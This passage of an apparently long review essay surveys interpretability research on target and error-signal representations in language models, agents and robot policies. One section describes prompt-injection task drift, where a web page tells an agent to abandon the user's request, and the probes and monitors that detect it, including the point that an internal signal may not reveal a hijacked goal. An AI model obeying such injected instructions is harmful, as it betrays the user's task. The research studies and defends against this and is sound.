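This account is simplest when one short word is the obvious continuation. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model handles words made of several tokens, or cases where several words of different lengths are likely. One general solution would be to take the probability of every word too long to fit and give it to the newline. Haiku's predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without newlines, so it doesn't seem to do this.

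### Editing the count and the remainder

To change the count in the aluminum example, the researchers subtracted the average activations for a count of 42 and added the averages for another count. They did this in three early layers, on the last two tokens. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted it to the six dimensions of the curve. Replacing the remainder in the two dimensions that the boundary heads write to also changed the newline prediction. Both edits inserted values that occur in ordinary text, so the changes are unlikely to result from damage to the model's processing.

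Setting either the count's dimensions or the remainder's dimensions to zero made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline.

The researchers also used the mechanism to design a text that misleads the model. In files that record changes to code, the string @@ marks a place where the model might need to restart its count, and some of the counting heads attend to it as well as to newlines. Inserting @@ into the aluminum example, where it has no such meaning, disrupted the prediction of a newline, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original text. The researchers tested 180 two-character strings, and most had a moderate effect that left the newline as the most likely token. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, such as }} and ||. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from newlines tended to have larger effects.

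The illusion resembles the undersized wheels that distort a cruise control's speed reading, but it is less clear which measurement the illusion corrupts. Restarting the count at @@ would lower the model's estimate of the current line's length, which would explain why it no longer breaks the line. But the heads involved attend to @@ from newline tokens, where the model encodes the width, so its estimate of the width may also have been wrong.

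### Was the target ever edited?

Gurnee and colleagues do not report editing the width itself. They leave open how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line so far or an average weighted toward recent lines.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) later edited a target length in another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They first gave it requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When the requested length was below 11 words, the model almost always matched it. Patching showed that the model reads the target length from the token "-word" up to layer 18. Three attention heads in that layer respond to this token at overlapping distances from the end of the sentence, and their combined output is largest just before the end.

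The researchers then gave the model text containing two random strings of equal length, followed by a third whose end it had to predict. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a text with shorter strings. The original strings were 30, 40 or 50 characters long, and the shorter ones were 10 to 24. After the replacement, the model predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as when it read text containing the shorter strings.

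This is good evidence that the activations at the closing marks set the target. But the researchers replaced all the activations there, so the experiment doesn't separate a length code from anything else those activations encode. They also only shortened the target. Lengthening it would be a useful check, because the model would have to continue past the point where it would normally stop.

In the three heads, position and target length lie on matching curves, as they do in Haiku's boundary heads. Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the model's codes for target lengths it had inferred from strings with its codes for lengths stated in the instructions, and the two corresponded closely. When they searched a large collection of text for places where the heads' output was high, they found the ends of tweets, table cells and lines of haiku. They selected these examples by hand, so the examples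 show the variety of uses but not how common each is.

### Other models and other quantities

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the character count in five families of open models. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 per cent of newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines. In most models, the count was easiest to read between the third and sixth layers, and three dimensions captured almost all the variance of the averages.

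These results confirm the curve but not the comparison, because T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters. The remainder is therefore always 150 minus the count, so a probe that decodes one also decodes the other. Distinguishing a perceived state (the count) from an error signal (the remainder) requires varying the width, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used many line widths and found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three dimensions made the model break lines in the wrong places, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the count's activations towards a perfect spiral, without training the model on where to break lines. This reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on line breaks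 reduced it to 4.6.

When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaned-up spiral into the original model, the average error fell just to 12.9. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training made, rather than from a less noisy count. A researcher who retrains a supposed target code and sees better behaviour should therefore also patch that code on its own.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined other ordered quantities: bracket depth, code indentation, the position of a cell in a table and the size of a number. In three models, the averages for bracket depth and table column lay mostly along one dimension. Those for indentation spanned two or three dimensions, and those for number size spanned four or five, in no clear order. In Qwen3-4B, the attention heads that most rearranged the indentation representation kept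 its values in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with the count, but the heads that rearranged the number representation didn't. Bassi and Tomar tested whether swapping these dimensions changed a probe's predictions, but not whether it changed what the models wrote.

The models also seem to encode each kind of order separately. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that digits, months and words for size each have their own ordered subspace in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with no general direction for order. A researcher who finds the directions that encode a target in one task therefore can't assume that they encode the target in another, although Llama's countdown heads do serve several tasks.

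In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed the counting curve as it formed in a small transformer trained on a single line width. The curve appeared fairly suddenly during training, at about the time the model began to break lines accurately. Removing the count's dimensions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape. This ties the curve to line breaking more closely than a probe on the finished network could. But because the width was fixed, the model could have learned a constant threshold without encoding a target.

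### The comparison as a candidate control loop

Haiku does well on the test of separate encoding. Probes can decode the line width at the newlines and the character count at the current token, and the two codes have little in common until a boundary head transforms them.

Stability under disturbance works differently in a transformer than in a fly. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing later in a line can alter the width encoded at the last newline. The target width could still change from one line to the next. A paragraph often ends with a short line, and a model that took the width only from the latest line would then start breaking lines too early. Haiku has features for how much room was left when a line ended early, which suggests that it compares finished lines with a width from earlier lines. A researcher could test this by inserting one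 short line and measuring the width encoded at the next newline.

The best evidence for control of the resting place is the edit to string lengths in Llama, a different model doing a related task. Making the same edit at Haiku's newlines would close this gap. If a researcher raised the encoded width from 50 to 60 at every earlier newline, Haiku should write "aluminum" on the current line.

The comparison is the strongest part of the case. An error signal should stay the same when width and count both rise by one. The boundary heads behave roughly this way, matching each count with a slightly larger width over a range from 40 to 150. The match can't be exact, because the count becomes less precise as it rises. An error signal should also change sign at the target, but the remainder rarely falls below zero, since words that don't fit move to the next line. The sign changes one step later, when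 the model compares the remainder with the length of the next word.

The correction test has a mixed result. Injecting a false remainder changed the line break, and removing the remainder did specific damage. However, these experiments all measured next-token prediction after a fixed text, without letting the model continue writing and correct an error.

### A limit rather than a value to hold

Even with a complete comparator, line breaking isn't a form of regulation, because the line width is an upper limit rather than a target. With a width of 50, a line of 42 characters is correct if the next word needs 10. A thermostat set to 20 °C responds when the room is too cold, but nothing in the circuit that Gurnee and colleagues describe pushes the character count up towards 50. The count rises with every word anyway, until a newline resets it. Line breaking is more like a car's speed limiter,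 which does nothing while the car stays below the limit.

A speed limiter is a control system that enforces a reference value from one side, and it needs a closed loop to do so. Haiku often has no closed loop, so the width often isn't a reference value even in this sense. When the model reads a finished document, its predictions have no effect on the text. The loop closes only when it reads its own output, because its newlines then reset the count.

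When the model is writing, its own lines also become evidence about the width. Suppose it mistakenly writes a line of 56 characters in a text with a width of 50. If it takes the width from the longest line so far, the target moves to 56 and stays there. If it averages recent lines, the target moves less, but several mistakes in the same direction could still make it drift. To test this, a researcher could insert one overlong line while the model is writing and record the width code and the lengths of the next 20 lines. A return to 50 would be evidence that something holds the width steady, while a lasting shift would mean that the model follows whatever width it has most recently seen.

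Models also encode an estimate of how much of their answer is left. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining. They then edited this estimate in Llama-3.1-8B as it wrote, by adding the probe's direction to one layer with various strengths and signs. The model's answers ranged from 0.65 to 1.21 times their normal length. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait".

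If the estimate measured the distance to a fixed length, it would fall by one with every token, whatever the model wrote. Instead, it rises when the answer apparently needs more work, so it looks more like a forecast than an error signal. The probe may also just respond to the word "Wait", and Merzouk and colleagues stress that they haven't shown the model uses the estimate. Asking for an answer of exactly 200 words would set a target. If the model regulated its length, inserting a 50-word digression would then make the rest of the answer about 50 words shorter.

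## Language-model agents: reading the goal's position and trying to change it

The line-breaking experiments mostly measured a single prediction after a fixed text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a language model in a closed loop, where it had to steer an agent across a grid to a goal square. They could decode the goal's approximate position from the model's activations, but editing them one layer at a time never changed the agent's next move.

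### A language model in a grid

The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. At each step it received the whole grid as text, with one token per square: A for the agent, G for the goal, # for a wall and _ for an open square. It reasoned briefly in writing and then chose up, down, left or right. A program moved the agent and returned the new grid. The grids had 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open rooms to mazes with only one route to the goal. The researchers had also planned to hide parts of the grid, but they dropped the plan because the model kept turning back and walking into known dead ends. The goal's position was therefore in the input at every step, as the cheese's was for the maze-solving mouse, so the model never had to remember it.

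The model made more mistakes in harder grids. In the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 78.7 per cent in the largest. The share of wrong moves rose from zero in open rooms to a third in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model showed no sign of the mouse's attraction to one corner.

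In some grids the agent needed a key to open a door in its way, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also partly explain this behaviour, because it described how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door.

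### Decoding a map

To find out what the model encodes about the grid, the researchers recorded the residual stream at three tokens that mark the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. Given these activations and the coordinates of one square, a probe classified the square as wall, open, goal, agent or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produces a map. With activations from layer 15, a nonlinear probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its best result was 75.7 per cent, on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe.

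The nonlinear probe recognised the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, which blurred the decoded map. It identified walls less reliably. When the researchers took only the most likely square for the goal and for the agent, the probe was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

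Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. The design of the linear probe is a simpler explanation. With this input, its score for "goal" at the square (x, y) has the form

w·h + ax + by + c

where h is the list of activations. A different grid changes h, which raises or lowers the score of every square by the same amount. The highest score therefore stays at the same square, whatever the activations contain. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the goal's row and column from h alone.

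After the model had finished reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Another decoder was trained to predict the agent's next ten moves together. It predicted the first move correctly in 41.5 per cent of cases using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent using those from after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning worked better, though the decoder got only 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences right. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

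Even 66.5 per cent is surprisingly low, because by the time the model writes its answer, it assigns its chosen move a probability close to 1. The model must be getting the move partly from somewhere other than what the decoder reads, most likely from the text of its own reasoning, which it can still attend to.

The closest thing to an error signal in the study is the length of the shortest route from the agent to the goal. Probes for this length were wrong by 2.7 to 3.4 steps on average and accounted for 36 to 47 per cent of the variance. Grid size could explain some of that accuracy, because larger grids have longer routes, and the study doesn't report how well size alone predicts the distance. Route length also doesn't indicate direction, and according to the paper it determines the best value an agent can achieve in these grids, so the probes may equally be decoding a value estimate.

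### Do the moves fit the decoded map?

If the goal is two squares above the agent but the probe places it two squares to the right, a move to the right is incorrect on the true grid but correct on the decoded one. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the agent's incorrect moves were correct on the decoded grid. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

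The figure is hard to judge without a baseline. One or two of the four moves are usually right on any map, so some of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would be right even on a map with random errors. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid in 61 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the grid. Overall, 86.9 per cent of moves were right on the true grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. If the model steered by the decoded map, more moves should be right on that map than on the true grid.

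The researchers attribute this to picking a single square from a blurred map. When they allowed for several likely positions of the goal and the agent, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct. Another explanation, at least as likely, is that the model has more exact information than the probe recovers, since the grid is still in the prompt.

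### Edits that failed and edits that worked

For the patching experiments, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs in which no move was correct for both grids and the model chose a correct move for each. They copied activations from one run into the other at all the grid's tokens, only the tokens of the changed squares, the tokens just before the reasoning, or those just after it. In 456 runs with an edit to layer 7, 15 or 23, the model's move never changed.

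Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but only when done at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs where both grids required the same move, the model never changed its answer, so the edits weren't simply disrupting it.

These successes are weak evidence that the model has an internal code for the goal. Copying the activations at every layer for the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid to read, and copying them at every layer for the last token before the answer probably also copies the chosen move. In the maze agent, by contrast, changing a single activation often sent the mouse somewhere else.

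Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model distributes the information over many layers, so that an edit to one layer leaves enough of the original in the others. The model may also retrieve the information from the prompt again. In each layer, every later token can attend to the grid's tokens as they are in that layer. If a researcher edits the grid's tokens at layer 15, later tokens could already have retrieved information from the original grid in earlier layers. Edits at the end of the prompt are even easier to bypass, because later tokens can attend directly to the grid. But editing the grid's own tokens at layer 7 also failed, which fits this explanation only if later tokens retrieve the information they need within the first seven layers.

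The third possibility is that the probes read something the model doesn't use, such as a leftover summary of the prompt. The comparison with the true grid partly supports this. A researcher could separate the three explanations by editing the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and checking where the move changes. Blocking later tokens from attending to the original grid would test rereading directly.

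### A robot policy that rereads its instruction

The best evidence for rereading comes from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which is a language model trained to control a robot. It takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, studied it in a simulated scene that allows ten tasks, so that only the instruction determines what the arm should do.

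OpenVLA produces each movement one number at a time. At layer 8, the first number depends almost entirely on the instruction tokens. From layer 16 onward, it depends mostly on the last token of the prompt. When the researchers replaced that token's activations at layer 16 with activations from a run with a different instruction, the first number moved 95 per cent of the way to its new value, but the other five moved by at most 4 per cent. The model produces those later numbers at new tokens, which can still attend to the original instruction.

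In full runs, this edit never sent the arm to the other task, and neither did editing all the text tokens in the prompt. In all, none of the 158 attempts with patches to the prompt or fixed steering vectors in layers 12 to 20 redirected the arm. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's tokens at layer 8 redirected 12 of 18 runs, and editing every action token at layer 24 as the model produced it redirected 15 of 18. An edit to a goal therefore has to be made before information about the original goal reaches later tokens, or be repeated at every token the model produces. The failures with GPT-OSS-20B, where each edit changed only one layer, may have the same cause.

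The experiment also shows how a goal probe can mislead. With the instruction "do not put the bowl on the stove", a probe on OpenVLA's activations gave much the same reading as without the "do not". None of the ten instructions in the model's final training contained a negation. The robot carried out the forbidden task in 79 per cent of runs with such prohibitions. In the rest it completed no task, but a monitor based on the probe flagged those runs too.

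Srivastava and Aqlan also changed the instruction partway through a run and tested whether the probe could detect that the robot wasn't following the new one. The probe scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A probe given the picture and the words of the instruction, but no access to the model, scored 0.87. This comparison would be useful for any goal probe, because a model's activations can encode the goal just by encoding the prompt.

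### Speed and height: a push or a new target?

Steering that directly alters a robot policy's actions can look like a change to its setpoint. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons whose output favours words such as "slow", "fast" or "up", and held the activations of 10 or 20 of them at a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's movements were on average 28 per cent larger with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm running a different policy, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons had hardly any effect.

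For speed, a push is the more plausible explanation in OpenVLA, because the model chooses each movement from the current image alone. A single image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, so the model has no perceived speed to compare with a target speed. In the speed test on the real arm, the researchers calculated the slower movements, but the arm always executed the unedited ones, so the test couldn't show whether the policy would settle at a new speed.

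Height is different, because the camera can show it, so an edit could in principle shift a target height.

Steering with a fixed strength can also make the model fail at its task. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that the strongest setting cut OpenVLA's success rate from 71 per cent to 27 per cent when steering for height, and to under 2 per cent when steering for speed. They replaced the fixed strength with a PID controller that adjusts the steering according to the gap between the arm's measured height or speed and a chosen target. The setpoint and the comparator are therefore ordinary software outside the network, as they were for the drone. With this controller, the success rate stayed at 71 per cent or slightly above, but the arm's speed hardly changed. On the four main groups of tasks, the arm averaged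 14.3 cm/s, compared with 14.2 without steering, although the target was 30. On another benchmark, the speed rose from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s. The success rate may have stayed high mainly because the controller changed so little.

Steering can also improve an agent without changing its target. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) computed steering vectors for agents that act through text by contrasting successful and failed attempts at similar earlier tasks, or useful and useless steps within one such attempt. With the task still given in the prompt, adding these vectors raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3.

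### Sending the arm to a different object

Researchers have also given a robot policy a new target. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is a small group of numbers instead of one. The researchers told a robot arm to put one of two objects on a table into a basket. Throughout each run, they edited two or three features at the token that named the requested object. In all 60 trials, with the objects and basket in random positions, the arm reached for the other object, and in 56 it put that object in the basket.

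The same edit sent the arm to a different place in each trial, depending on where the other object lay, which a push in a fixed direction couldn't do. This is good evidence that the edit controlled where the arm came to rest. But the edit amounts to replacing a word in the instruction, so it doesn't show whether the network compares the arm's position with the object's.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) follows the target further into the network by separating three things the policy needs: which object to pick up, where each object is, and which place to reach for. Suppose the instruction is to pick up an apple on the left, with a banana on the right. In a second run, the researchers swap the two objects and ask for the banana, so the arm again reaches left. Copying the requested object's identity from the second run into the first should send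 the arm right, to the banana, while copying the place to reach for should change nothing.

In the three policies tested, the object's name matters in early layers at the noun, and the layout matters at the image tokens. The target position appears later, mostly at text tokens. The part of the network that generates movements gets this position mainly through connections from one to three adjacent layers. Patching the connections between two runs with the same target position moved the arm by at most about 2 per cent of the distance between the two reaches. When the target positions differed, patching three adjacent connections in one policy moved the arm almost 70 per cent of that distance. A version of this policy trained with only 3 of its 36 connections succeeded in 46.7 per cent of simulated tasks, compared with 46.9 per cent for the original.

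This code for a place is a better candidate for a setpoint than the decoded goal in the text grids, because it clearly affects the movement and is distinct from both the word and the picture. However, all the patching was done at the first moment of a run, with the arm in its starting position, so it doesn't show whether the code stays fixed while the arm moves. The paper leaves open whether the code is a coordinate or part of a movement plan, and a plan should change as the arm advances.

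### Task drift: a comparison made by an observer

A language-model agent can lose its task when it reads outside text. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to do something else. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, detect such instructions by recording the activations of the last token twice, once after the user's request alone and once after the request and the page together. They then subtract:

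Δ = h(request and page) − h(request)

A linear probe on Δ at each model's best layer separated clean pages from pages with an injected instruction, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in all six models. The probe was trained on harmless injected tasks but also detected malicious ones. In one model, it also distinguished a question addressed to the model from the same question embedded in ordinary prose.

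A program outside the model stores the first set of activations and computes Δ by subtraction. Although Δ resembles an error signal, the experiment doesn't show that the model computes this difference itself or uses it to return to the user's task. A second detector, which measures a learned distance between the two sets of activations, gave similar distances whether or not the model obeyed the injected instruction, so the distance indicates that the model has encountered an injected instruction but not whether it has abandoned the user's task.

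Later work found similar signals in agents that use tools. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) warns that a model may represent a risk and still take an unsafe action. *DriftNet* (2026) cites probes that detect exposure to injected instructions in eight models with an AUC above 0.90. However, it also cites a study that found near-perfect scores can come from irrelevant differences between the texts.

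Other monitors work without activations. MELON, one of the monitors surveyed in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), hides the user's request and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they don't depend on the request. This tests whether the stated goal affects behaviour, though the monitor, not the agent, makes the comparison.

An internal error signal might not reveal this kind of drift. If an injected instruction replaces the agent's target, a comparator inside the model would measure the distance to the new target, and the error would shrink as the agent carried out the attacker's task. Only a system that still held the user's original request could detect the difference between that request and the new target.

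## Disturbing a language model and watching it recover

Steering a model's activations towards another topic is a cleaner disturbance than injecting an instruction, because the prompt still contains only the user's request. If the model returns to the request while it is still being steered, some part of it may be comparing its text with the request. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that one large model occasionally returns to the request under steering.

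### Pushing a model off its topic

The researchers used 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet. For each response, they picked a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question and added its direction to one layer's activations at every token the model wrote. They left out features with abstract labels because drift towards an abstract topic is harder to recognise.

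A weak push does nothing, and a very strong one produces gibberish, so the researchers tuned the strength for each feature until the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the text explicitly started over, with words such as "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the feature's topic.

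In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while the researchers steered it towards a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses, and its last attempt improved on its first in 3.8 per cent of all responses. Four smaller models, one from the Llama family and three from Gemma 2, each improved on their first attempt in less than 1 per cent of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. With steering vectors computed from Wikipedia article titles, without a sparse autoencoder, Llama-3.3-70B improved on its first attempt at a similar rate, 3.6 per cent.

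A recovery rate of one in 26 would be too low for a working cruise control, but it probably understates the model's resistance. The judge counts only announced restarts, so it misses responses that drift back to the topic without comment. The tuning also hides silent resistance, because if a model strongly resisted the steering, the researchers would have steered harder until its score fell to 30. On the other hand, they chose the steering layer for Llama-3.3-70B partly because it gave clearer recoveries, and they acknowledge that this could bias the comparison with other models.

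A model can also restart more often without getting better at recovering. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track after any drift, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7 per cent of responses, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. Training Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction had the same result.

### What sets off a restart

The model might detect the steering itself, or it might just respond to the off-topic text it has written. To test these possibilities separately, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. When the model was steered throughout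 on the same questions, it restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and only about half of those restarts improved the answer.

The difference in restarts is partly a selection effect, because choosing long off-topic openings excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. The difference in success is easier to explain, because the steering affects both the first and second attempts.

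McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the visible text is enough to trigger a restart, without an internal monitor that detects steering. This counts against the idea that the model senses the tampering, but the restart could still be feedback. A cruise control corrects for hills by measuring speed, without sensing the hills themselves. Similarly, a model that restarts because its text doesn't fit the question would be using the text as its measurement and the question as its target.

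The experiment doesn't show whether the network makes that comparison or has learned that some kinds of muddled text often precede "Wait". To test this, a researcher could keep the off-topic opening and change the question. If the network makes the comparison, a passage about standing and sitting should set off a restart after a question about probability, but not after a question about posture.

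### Twenty-six features

To search for an internal signal, the researchers compared two sets of question-answer pairs. The first paired each of the 38 questions with one unsteered answer to it, and the second shuffled those answers so that every question had the wrong one. Both sets contain the same questions and answers, so a feature that responded only to the question, or only to the answer, would have the same average in both. A reliable difference has to come from how well the question and answer fit together, which is what an internal comparison of the two would measure.

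The search returned 26 features, which the researchers at first called "off-topic detectors". They dropped the name because only 14 were clearly more active with the wrong answer, and several were more active with the right one. The features' automatically generated labels, which are often unreliable, include hesitation markers in speech and the acknowledgments sections of academic papers.

In 146 steered responses that recovered, the features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in 50 responses that had stayed on topic from the start. After the correction, they were still 2.1 times as active as in the on-topic responses. An error signal could behave this way, because a proportional controller under a constant push keeps some leftover error, but so could any feature that responds to a mixture of topics. A more informative comparison would use off-topic responses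 in which the model never restarted. If the features drive restarts, they should be less active in those responses.

Setting all 26 features to zero during steering cut the share of responses with a restart by 25 per cent, from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the share of successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. First attempts scored about the same. Setting random features with similar activity to zero produced no reduction. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, although most restarts don't depend on them.

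The evidence from 20 new questions is much weaker. Removing the whole set lowered successful recoveries from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent (from 12 responses to 9). Removing only the features that were more active off topic also lowered the rate, as did removing only the others. A simple detector would not explain the effect of removing the others. The other half of the correction test would be to switch the features on during a good answer and see whether the model starts over for no reason.

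### Staying on topic afterwards

A language model tends to continue text in the direction it is already going, so once it has written a few relevant sentences, those alone may keep it on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation on 447 recoveries, using a judge that scored only relevance. Steered text with no help scored 8.7. When the steered model continued from a clean, relevant passage of the same length as the text after the correction, the continuation scored 30.4. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. The natural correction therefore raised the score 2.1 times as much as the clean passage did, by about 46 points compared with 22.

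The researchers think this sustained resistance needs explaining more than the restart does. They offer three possible explanations. The wording of a correction may guide the network more strongly than a generic passage does, restarting may activate other mechanisms, or the network may use the steering itself as information about which topic to suppress.

Selection could also account for some of the gap. The researchers count a response as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the text with the highest score had already been selected for turning out well. They did not filter the continuations of clean passages this way. To remove this advantage, a researcher could truncate every response, including the failures, just after the restart phrase, have the steered model write the rest several times, and score all the results.

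### Compensation without a target

A network can also counteract a disturbance within one forward pass. A forward pass is the computation that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual sentences to complete, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other sentences. The score of the model's preferred next token fell by much less than the layer's own contribution to it.

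After an ablation, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, and some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less. Together, these changes offset about 70 per cent of the loss from ablations in the middle of the network. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network while it learns, so practice at coping with missing parts doesn't explain the effect.

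*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of how simple the mechanism for recovery can be. An early part of the network adds x to a token's score, and a later part that reads the result subtracts 0.7x. With x = 1, the two parts together add 0.3. If a researcher removes the early part, the later one has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By the test for the controlled variable, the score would seem well controlled, since the disturbance had less than a third of its expected effect. But the network has no target for the score, and the later part only cancels a fixed fraction of what it reads.

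Some of the repair happens without any other part responding. Just before the final prediction, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing one attention head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else in it larger than it would have been with the head intact. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to this rescaling. They also found that the network might barely compensate for the loss of a head at one token and overcompensate at another. They came to suspect that much of the effect is a by-product of forcing networks into states that no real input produces, though they had begun by assuming that the repair was purposeful.

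They also discuss a hypothesis closer to control, in which each layer's input is a draft of the final prediction and the layer reduces the remaining error. In support, they found heads that contribute less when a researcher adds the head's own output to its input in advance. This would be expected if the head were reducing an error, because the added output would already have removed some of it. Other heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be repaired in this way, so the hypothesis can't cover the whole network.

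Layers oppose one another in undamaged networks too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution typically pointed partly against that of the layer before it. When the researchers scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew nearly in proportion. The next layer cancelled some directions completely and strengthened others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this. The pattern may also explain why steering often requires such large boosts, since the next layer could remove part of what the researcher adds.

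Silent compensation could explain part of the resistance that follows a correction, but not why an unsteered model writes "Wait" after reading off-topic text. It also makes the ablation of the 26 features harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may have compensated for some of their effect. A researcher could distinguish fixed compensation from a comparison with the question by keeping the push the same and changing the question. Fixed compensation would oppose a push towards body positions whatever the user had asked, while a comparator would stop opposing it if the user had asked about body positions.

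### Comparing a reply with the intended one

Another way to look for a comparison is to make a model appear to have said something it didn't choose. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply (a prefill). When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called the word an accident. But if he had added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations over the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

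Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. A vector for an unrelated word worked less well than the matching one, and adding the matching vector after the reply had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. In a separate test, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to report concepts planted in its activations. At the best settings, it detected and named them in about 20 per cent of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept.

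Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the reply against a record of what it had been about to say. He suggests that attention heads could do this by matching a query for the actual reply with a key for the intended one, much as Haiku's boundary heads match a character count with a line width. Alternatively, because the vector changed the activations at the sentence itself, it may have made "bread" a natural association with that sentence, and the model may have judged the fit afresh without consulting any record. The models could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector hadn't replaced the words, but it could have changed what the models associated with them.

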